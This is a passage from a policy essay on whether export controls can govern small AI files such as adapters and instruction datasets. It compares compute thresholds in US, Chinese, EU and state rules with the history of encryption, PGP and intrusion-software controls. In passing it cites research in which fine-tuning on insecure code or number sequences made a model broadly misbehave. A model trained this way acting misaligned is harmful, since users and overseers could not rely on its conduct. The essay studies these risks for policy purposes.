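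In the *s1* experiment, for example, training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the run used no more than about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. The threshold in several of the rules below is 10^26 operations, four million times higher.

### The American entry for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covered the "parameters" of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting them to any country required a licence, except for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries if the companies met certain security conditions. Officials would refuse licences for other recipients by default.

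BIS chose computing power as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research that the two rise together when the architecture stays the same. It said it would consider better measures if any appeared. It did not control models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. The threshold also rose automatically as open models improved, because a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

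The entry's treatment of small files depended on two definitions. "Parameters" meant any value learned during training, such as weights and biases. "Operations" included later training such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data.

Read literally, these definitions include an adapter for a covered closed model. The numbers in the adapter are values learned during training, and the operations that produced them are added to the 10^26 already used to train the base model. The definition sets no minimum size, so even a 13-number TinyLoRA-style adapter would have needed a licence. A lawyer could argue that the entry controlled the parameters of a model, and that an adapter is only an addition to one. The rule's purpose supports this narrower reading. BIS worried that a thief with the weights would have permanent use of everything the model could do, whereas someone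 who steals only an adapter has nothing that can run on its own. Still, the literal reading seems stronger, because BIS wrote "any value" and explicitly counted fine-tuning. The same doubt doesn't arise for a merged model, because it contains the whole base model.

Adapters for open-weight models were almost entirely exempt. The entry excluded published weights, and also models made by training published weights further, up to a limit. BIS set that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. A summary in the National Law Review gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, but even the lower figure is about three times the computing used in the original training of the 70-billion-weight model. The stated aim was to leave people free to fine-tune open models for useful purposes, but the exclusion depended only on the amount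 of computing, so it applied equally to harmful fine-tuning.

The entry did not cover instruction datasets, because a dataset is not a set of learned values. BIS also did not count the work of assembling one. The entry did not mention distillation either. If someone trained a smaller model on a covered model's answers, only the smaller model's own training counted towards the threshold, even though the answers carried over some of what the larger model had learned at great expense.

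Other parts of the regulation were equally permissive about fine-tuning. BIS (2025) let approved foreign data centres fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% of the original training operations. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the 70-billion-weight model from scratch almost four times. The conditions for these data centres also stated that they did not prevent the intentional publication of "model weights, data, or code". BIS did close one loophole by keeping covered foreign models made with American chips under the rule after someone fine-tuned or compressed them, even on other hardware.

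BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, and it formally did so in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinds the rule, confirms that BIS never enforced it. There are therefore no licence decisions to show how officials would have treated an adapter, and the entry is mainly useful as the most detailed attempt so far to write model weights into export law.

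### China's draft list and the duty to register

China has since proposed export controls of its own. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which opened a public consultation on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The announcement also required exports of these 40 technologies to be registered from that day.

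Comments on the draft closed on November 15. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), published on November 2, still described the controls as proposed. The bans and licensing requirements take effect only when a final catalogue is issued, and the duty to register lasts until then.

The draft has three tests for restricting the core technology of a large model, and meeting any one of them is enough. As 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, lists them, they are:

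- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The second test can catch models that the first misses. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, so a model can have more than 2 trillion parameters and still need fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The third can catch a model that is small and cheap but unusually good. Neither test helps much with an adapter, which on its own has perhaps a few million parameters and isn't ranked. An adapter for a restricted closed model might count as part of that model's core technology, but the tests describe whole models.

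The same article applies the tests to four Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is entirely closed. The open versions of the others are not restricted because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or an academic paper. An adapter posted for one of these open models would be excluded for the same reason.

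A first release is treated differently. The ministry told reporters that making AI technology open source counts as export, but would get an automatic licence more or less on application, according to answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). So a Chinese developer would have to notify the government before publishing restricted technology, whereas an American developer can normally publish without asking anyone. The ministry would then know who was releasing what, even if it seldom refused. Banned technology presumably could not get such a licence.

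Some of the draft's entries don't depend on size. One would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and another would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Even a small adapter could plausibly fall under the first if it makes a model good at writing malware. How much these entries cover depends on what officials accept as a "technology", which might or might not include a text file of examples.

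Two further tests concern the origin of the training data. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and would restrict those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses both terms for data that could harm national security or the wider public interest in the wrong hands, and core data is the more sensitive class. These tests suit small files better than a count of operations, because a thousand sensitive records can matter a great deal. But they control the model trained on the data, not the data itself. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that officials were also consulting companies about controls on training data. The groups the ministry named in October were large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

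Any exception for small amounts of sensitive data would weaken such a test. If a rule ignored protected data that made up less than 0.1% of a model's training data, the limit for the 70-billion-weight model would be 15 billion tokens, or 5,000 times the 3-million-token dataset. Someone could fine-tune the model entirely on protected records and stay far below that limit. But if officials counted only the data from the last round of training, the protected share would be 100% and the exception would not apply. Officials face the same choice with computing power, which they can measure for the modification alone or as a fraction of the model's total.

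The registration duty is already binding. Under 商务部's announcement, an exporter of a listed technology must register it on a government website before doing any of the following:

- transferring ownership of it abroad
- licensing it for use abroad
- letting its owner or controller become a foreign party
- exporting it in some other way for which the ministry has specifically required registration

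The form covers who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, its purpose and the value of the deal. Exports that had begun but not finished by October 16 also count. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so for now the draft's tests have some legal effect.

These triggers describe business deals. A company that licenses an unpublished malware-analysis adapter to a partner in Singapore might well have to register. A student who uploads an adapter under an open-source licence is technically also licensing people abroad to use it, but seems unlikely to fill in a form that asks for the expected price. The ministry could learn of the company's deal from contracts and payments, but the student's upload leaves no such records.

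China's draft also does not restrict most remote use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers installing a restricted model overseas but not access through a programming interface. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that it also excludes apps, web services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Foreign customers could therefore still collect a restricted model's answers and build an instruction dataset from them. The draft is much narrower in this respect than the American letter of June 2026, which treated any foreigner's use of Fable as an export.

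### Rules for developers in Europe, California and New York

Export rules apply when something crosses a border. Other laws impose safety and transparency duties on developers of large models, and must define when someone who modifies a model also counts as a developer.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which the provider must then assess and reduce. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold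 is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold generally has to document only the modification.

Even the lowest of these figures, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, is some 26,000 times what the 3-million-token fine-tuning takes. The Commission accepted that few modifications would meet its test at first. The test makes sense for its purpose, because requiring every company that adapts a chatbot to its own products to repeat the original developer's paperwork would be wasteful. The Act also defines training more broadly than 4E091 did, since its preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. That could add a good deal to the total for a dataset like *s1*'s, where another model wrote every answer, but the total would still be far below the lowest threshold.

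California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the definition does not mention distillation. Counting later training stops a company from splitting one large training run into stages to stay below the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing themselves. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

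New York's legislature addressed distillation in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers set this far lower threshold because they had seen that a cheaper model can gain much of an expensive one's ability. But training *s1* on Gemini's answers cost a few tens of dollars, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the $5 million threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

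The table shows how much further training would bring the 70-billion-weight model, or the person training it, under three of these rules. The example assumes the model is open-weight.

| Rule | Amount of further training that counts | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4E091 (rescinded) | More than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a higher floating limit | At least 48 trillion |
| EU guidelines | More than one third of the original, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations | 5 trillion |
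| SB 53 | Enough to bring the total above 10^26 operations | 223 trillion |
| *A typical small fine-tuning run* | *1.3 × 10^18 operations* | *3 million* |

In each case the developer would need to train the model on additional text equal to at least a third of the text used in its original training. Someone could repeat a 3-million-token fine-tuning run more than 1.6 million times before reaching even the European figure.

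### Why a lower threshold would not help

A legislature could set a much lower threshold for modifications, say 10^18 operations. A good consumer graphics card can do around 10^14 useful operations a second and would reach that threshold in about three hours. The rule would cover many hobbyists and small firms, nearly all doing something harmless, and no inspector could measure what they did on their own machines. The rule would still miss steering vectors, which can take less computing than an adapter, and system prompts, which take none.

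A more basic problem is that the amount of computing used in training has little to do with a small file's effect. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, the insecure code and the secure code took about the same number of operations to train on, but only the insecure code misaligned the model. The thousand selected examples in *s1* likewise took about as much computing to train on as a random thousand, and worked better. For base models, more computing usually does mean more ability, so the measure is useful there. A small file gets most of its power from the base model, and the computing used to train that model was done earlier, usually at another company.

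Thresholds on data have similar problems. Some countries limit transfers of personal data by the number of people in a file, which makes sense if each record exposes one more person. But the danger of an instruction dataset does not rise steadily with the number of examples, and seventeen examples containing an unpublished method could be more dangerous than a million taken from textbooks.

### Testing what a file does, what it is for or what it contains

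A rule could measure capability instead of size. An examiner would load the adapter into its base model, or fine-tune a model on the dataset, and test what the result can do. China's draft already has tests of this kind for AI agents. According to 荣, the tool-use test restricts an agent if it supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it has to combine three or more. Another test covers planning, with chains of at least 20 subtasks and similar minimum scores. A small file that raises an agent's score from 88% to 91% would matter under such a test, even if the file took only minutes to train.

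Measuring a model's success rate precisely is expensive. If the true rate is near 90%, an examiner needs about 3,500 tasks to estimate it to within one percentage point, and each task may involve many steps. Tests for dangerous abilities cost even more because experts have to write the tasks and judge the answers. Each result also applies only to the base model and settings that the examiner tested. A thousand adapters for one base model can form 499,500 pairs, and users can vary the strength of each adapter in a pair.

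An exporter could get around a capability test by shipping a model that scores just under the limit and, a month later, an adapter that takes it over. To catch this, officials would have to know about both shipments and test the model and adapter together. They would also need to compare the result with the base model alone, because controlling the adapter achieves very little if the base model is public and can already do the task with a well-written prompt.

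A test of purpose takes much less work. Officials look at how the maker describes the file, who ordered it and what the messages about it say. This would work reasonably well against somebody who advertises an adapter for writing ransomware. It works badly against anyone who is discreet, because they can easily change the description without changing the file. Attackers and defenders also share many purposes. Both may want the same adapter for finding software flaws, so the government has to decide which of them is asking, and that can take longer than examining the file. A test of purpose also misses accidents, such as broad misbehaviour that the maker of a narrow dataset never intended.

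The last possibility is to examine the data, which works best when the danger lies in particular facts, such as the settings for a controlled manufacturing process, because an expert can point to the record that contains them. At ten minutes a record, reading a thousand records takes about 170 hours. Software can narrow the search by looking for known controlled terms, but it will miss facts phrased in unfamiliar ways and datasets like the number sequences that also made a model misbehave. With an adapter, there may be no data to read, so the examiner has to either ask the maker for the training data and trust that it is the right file, or question the adapted model and hope to ask about the right subject.

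These costs rule out testing every file on a public site. Testing looks more manageable for a small number of unpublished files that would be expensive to recreate and whose holders are known and can be made to hand over the data. For example, a laboratory could have two specialists review its unpublished toxicity measurements before sending them abroad. The review might take a few weeks, which is little work compared with remaking the data.

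## What export controls on encryption achieved

The United States has tried before to keep small, easily copied files from leaving the country. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the government treated most of this software as a munition, on the same list as missiles. It dropped most of the export controls in 2000. By then the controls had probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary software by several years, but people who looked for it had been able to get it since about 1992.

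### Licences and 40-bit keys

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, identifies two purposes behind the controls. One was to slow the spread of strong encryption so that American intelligence agencies could read foreign messages for longer. The other was to let the government learn what companies were building and influence it, since companies had to show the government an encryption product before exporting it.

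The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a licence, and a company that was refused one could not appeal to a court. Licensing was much easier for products on the Commerce Department's list. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and, by law, to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent.

Companies usually got their products onto the less restrictive export list by weakening them. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market programs qualified if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. If a program used a public-key method to exchange those keys, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms could generally get licences for stronger encryption.

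A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. By January 1996 an MIT student had done the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days, but it would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES). The Council found no analytical basis for the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

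When a program moved to the Commerce list, its source code generally stayed on the Munitions List because it was easier to modify than the object code, which was usually the only part that moved. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where users could plug in their own.

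The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's printed textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained encryption source code, but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, Peter Junger and Philip Karn each challenged the controls in court as restrictions on speech.

### How PGP left the country

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to the contents of messages. Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he sent the program to two friends on June 5. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other posted it to Usenet, a global system of discussion groups, and to bulletin boards around the country.

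Zimmermann asked the friend to mark the Usenet posting "US only" because he thought the label controlled where the posting would go, but it was only advisory and had little effect. Volunteers in several countries improved the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released version 2.0, which had much better encryption and supported about ten languages.

US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann soon afterwards. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that the maximum penalty for breaking the export law was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Federal prosecutors closed the case in January 1996, after three years, without charging Zimmermann, as Dubois announced in *News Release* (1996). They declined to give their reasons and warned against reading the decision as a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*.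 So no court decided whether posting a program online in the United States counts as exporting it.

The investigation also gave PGP publicity and, according to Zimmermann in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), made the program more popular. He also recalls Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, telling him that the agency had worried most about the source code, because it would teach many people to write strong encryption software themselves.

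While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann tested the more lenient treatment of paper. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a computer could scan. Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. He applied for clearance to export it, but booksellers abroad sold it before he had an answer. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (September 1995), Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 by scanning the book. He noted that international distributors seemed to ignore the foreword's warning that the book might not be exportable.

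Zimmermann's company later used the same method for version 5.0. According to a mailing-list post by Antonomasia (1997), *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, the company published the source code as books and exported them legally to Europe, where people scanned them back into electronic form. Scanning thousands of lines of code is tedious, but it had to be done only once because everyone else could copy the result.

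### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption products from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), required Commerce to control encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it conveyed, and so not to treat it as "technology". The order also let Commerce keep a control even if foreign companies sold comparable products, which removed one of the main advantages vendors had expected from the move.

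The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, put the order into effect that December. Its rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1996), let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to keep the permission.

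The rule also excepted the transferred encryption software from the publication exclusion, so Commerce kept control of it even after it became publicly available. The regulations covered source code on a disk or CD-ROM but not the same code printed in a book. The Bureau, evidently aware of what Zimmermann had done, reserved the right to control printed code that a computer could scan.

The government gave up most of this within four years. In 1998 it relaxed the controls on 56-bit products generally and retreated from the key-recovery requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed exports of products with keys of any length to individuals, companies and other non-government users everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting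 terrorism. Most products still needed a technical review first, but programmers could post open-source encryption code without one if they told the Bureau where it was or sent a copy. Under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as knowing about a prohibited export.

In 2011 BIS also removed publicly available mass-market encryption programs in object code from the EAR. It explained that anyone could already download these programs, so removing them from the EAR would not affect export policy (reprinted by the compliance firm Visual Compliance, 2011).

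Public encryption source code is now outside the EAR as well. Section 742.15, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, requires publishers to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that this broadly means unpublished or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. Publishers give notice by e-mailing the code's web address or a copy of the code. Non-public encryption products can still need classification or a licence, although most qualify for an exception.

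### Weaker defaults

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from large American software companies. They made about half their sales abroad, and maintaining separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, mostly because of marketing and support. Many therefore sold a single version with weak encryption to all their customers.

Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in the United States with 128-bit encryption. The version on its website had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American users could replace, and the National Research Council expected many of them not to bother replacing it.

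Foreign companies did not fill the gap at first. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no non-American manufacturer of general-purpose software with encryption. Separate encryption programs existed, but they were less convenient, and large companies were reluctant to rely on free software without a reputable vendor behind it. Many foreign products were also badly designed. In a small review of product brochures and manuals, the Council found a British program that accepted keys of a single character and an Israeli one with a "super-password" that its vendor supplied. It did not think American security programs were better on average.

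The Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. It could not say by how much, because few people used encryption even inside the United States, where no law stopped them. Many did not think about security. The slowdown mattered little for the most important intelligence targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers.

### Foreign products and the costs at home

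Critics of the controls relied heavily on counts of foreign products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 study.

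These counts show that a determined buyer could get strong encryption elsewhere, but not how many people did. Trusted Information Systems had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed, so it could not judge how good most of them were. The success of Brokat, a German company, is more direct evidence of lost business. A government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues reported that Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. It later won half the European market.

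*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) counted 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. That number can't be reliably compared with the 805 foreign products counted in 1999, because neither survey was complete and very few products appear in both. The later survey also provides little evidence of the export controls' effect, because it came sixteen years after they had mostly ended. Its purpose was to find out whether a law requiring back doors in American products would work, and the count supports the paper's argument that criminals could easily switch to foreign ones.

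The controls also harmed security. One multinational company had found it hard to use encryption at a support office because a Chinese firm owned the site, so the office did not qualify for the more generous treatment given to American-controlled firms. Chinese nationals apparently broke into the office and copied its files. Many sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid export problems, although the rules were not meant to restrict this use.

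The National Research Council advised the government to encourage widespread use of encryption. Tech Monitor reported that it also recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology improved. Even 56-bit keys soon looked inadequate, because in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

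### Export ciphers in 2015

Some of the harm appeared long after the government lifted the limits. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a cipher. The designers of this system included weak "export" options in the 1990s so that American products could communicate with the versions companies were allowed to sell abroad. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, when researchers published two attacks on them.

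Researchers announced the first, FREAK, in March. An attacker between a browser and a server alters the browser's opening message so that it requests an export cipher. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, which several popular browsers accepted because of a bug, though they had not requested one. The attacker can then work out the matching private key within hours, for about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic. Many servers used the same short key for a long time, so breaking one key could expose many connections. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable at the time of the announcement.

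Logjam, which followed in May, exploited the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the system's design, so browsers without the FREAK bug were also at risk. This method's security depends on a large prime number, and most of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

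There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack, and programmers could have removed the export options at any time after 2000. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and in 2015 they endangered people who had never bought an export product.

### How adapters and datasets compare

Adapters spread as easily as PGP did, and a "US only" notice on a download page would be no better at stopping them. The Commerce Department could keep published adapters under the EAR by making an exception like the one for encryption in 1996. That would probably deter American companies and large hosting sites, which BIS can identify and fine, but not people who post anonymously or live abroad. Unless the rule also covered paper, people could export adapters in print, as they did PGP. The 8-megabyte adapter described earlier would fill about 5,600 pages if printed as letters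 and digits, while the 13 numbers in the smallest TinyLoRA adapter would fit on one line.

The old export policy on software with sockets for encryption would be much harder to copy for adapters. Programs that run open-weight models can commonly load adapters, so a ban on exporting any software that accepts them would cover a great deal of ordinary AI software.

Encryption code runs on any computer, but an adapter works only with its base model. The developer of a closed model can therefore control the use of many adapters by guarding one set of weights, which no maker of encryption software could do. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, so an American limit on adapters would face at least as much foreign competition as the 40-bit limit did, and probably more.

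Some small files also differ greatly from encryption software in how much they cost to remake. Programmers everywhere could read about strong ciphers in academic journals, and IDEA, a cipher that PGP used, came from Switzerland. The *s1* dataset is similar because it is cheap to remake. But a dataset of unpublished laboratory measurements might have no foreign substitute. An export control on it could delay a rival for years, provided nobody leaks the data first. Encryption's history is therefore a good argument against controlling most small files, but a weak one against controlling such a dataset.

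Controlling vendors' defaults is likely to achieve less with adapters than it did with encryption. The NSA benefited whenever an ordinary user left weak encryption switched on, so it could gain a great deal even if determined people found something better. The main concern with an adapter for writing malware is the people determined to get it. Controlling what large companies include in their products could still reduce casual misuse and accidents from badly made adapters, but it would not stop someone looking for a harmful file.

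Key length also gave officials a convenient and reasonable guide to the strength of a well-designed cipher, although the limit they chose was arbitrary and soon out of date. There is no comparable measure for the small files that change AI models.

The risk that export controls weaken defences depends on the file. Restricting an adapter that only makes a model better at writing ransomware would make few people less safe. An adapter that helps a model find software flaws is more like encryption, because defenders need it too. If export rules led a company to give everyone a weaker version, as Netscape did with its free browser, American defenders would have a less effective tool, while attackers could still train their own adapter on an open model.

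## Controls on hacking tools, mapping software, gun files and autonomous code

After the United States gave up most of its controls on encryption, governments kept trying to restrict other software and files. Since 2013 they have targeted hacking tools, a type of program for analysing satellite images, files for printing guns, and a cryptocurrency service that runs without an operator. The controls had most effect on companies that sold or published something under their own name, and much less on copies that were already public. They could not stop code from running if nobody could switch it off.

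### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Each member then puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software", largely because researchers had found European companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

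The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. If they had controlled that too, someone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have been exporting it. For a spyware company, the controls covered the console from which a police force runs its operations, but not the code on the victim's phone. Access Now, a digital rights group, observed that many people misunderstood the controls, partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the entries that used it.

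In the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), BIS set out how it would apply the entries. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed almost all the usual exceptions. Officials would by default refuse a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS could also demand the relevant source code. It said that the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

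That last point alarmed security researchers. To persuade a company to fix a flaw, a researcher often has to send it a working exploit and explain how it was made, and the explanation could easily count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to warn a German router manufacturer privately. Under the rule on deemed exports, a company in California might also have needed one to explain an exploit to an Indian engineer on its own security team.

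The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the main objections into three: the entries covered more than their drafters intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and the control on technology could cripple security research.

### The exemption for public software

The controls never covered free public tools. The general notes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) exempt software and technology "in the public domain". Here the phrase means that the material is available without restrictions on passing it on, not that its copyright has expired. The exemption is much like the American publication exclusion. Anyone could therefore keep sharing the Metasploit Framework, a free, widely used toolkit for testing whether an attacker could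 break into a network, while a company selling a similar product privately could need a licence.

Under the 2015 draft, the exemption gave researchers a perverse incentive to publish exploits. They needed a licence to send an exploit privately to the company that could fix the flaw, but not to post it publicly, where criminals could download it.

### What the later exemptions changed

The United States dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries on equipment and software to "command and control" tools. They also exempted software that only provides basic updates and technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

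The exemption for disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, as long as the purpose is to resolve it. The researcher in Texas can now write to the German manufacturer. Privately sending the same exploit to a broker who resells exploits to governments does not count as disclosure.

BIS put the revised entries into American law with a 2021 rule that took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The rule created a licence exception that allows exports of these tools to most destinations. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, or government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China. It also generally excludes private customers in China, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American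 companies can receive most of the tools. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year, which would take exporters 84 hours in total and cost them $2,520. This estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, which is probably the larger burden. Still, the rule was far narrower than the 2015 draft, under which an ordinary report of a flaw could have required a licence.

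Governments could enforce these rules against vendors, and in some cases they did. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware company that had closed the year before, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But the strictness of licensing depended on the government running it. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries and withdrew it only in 2016. By then someone had broken into the company and posted about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including source code and working exploits. Withdrawing the licence could limit the company's sales but could not retrieve those files.

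These entries could apply to small files. An adapter trained specifically to make a model write exploits might count as software for generating intrusion software, and a dataset of unpublished exploits with explanations might count as technology for developing intrusion software, though BIS has not said so. A security company that sold either one privately would have reason to check, although the licence exception would cover most of its customers. If the company posted the file publicly, it would not be subject to the EAR.

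### Software for analysing satellite images

The intrusion-software entries were so broad that they covered the wrong people. In January 2020 BIS went to the other extreme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export one type of program to any country except Canada. The program had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network often used for images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. It also had to do all of the following:

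- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in a graphical interface, to collect examples with and without the object
- adjust the examples that contain the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern

The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees*, advised that a program missing any one of these features was probably not covered. A developer could therefore avoid the control by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands, which would make the program less convenient without reducing its capabilities. The definition was also unclear. SPIE, a professional society for optics, complained in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that BIS had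 not defined several key terms, including "rotational pattern" and "geospatial imagery".

The control could bind American companies and laboratories that developed such programs and knew about the rule. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, told its staff in *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* that software with these features would need a licence for export. The control did not bind foreign developers working with their own software. It also did not cover the two small files that such a program produces, which are the training dataset of marked examples and the weights of the trained network. An analyst abroad who received the weights could use them to look for vehicles without ever having the controlled program.

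BIS made the rule under a procedure for items that seem to need control but have no permanent entry yet. The procedure lets BIS act at once and take comments afterwards, but the classification lasts only a year. BIS can extend it for two more years if the government has asked the relevant international group, in this case Wassenaar, to adopt the control too.

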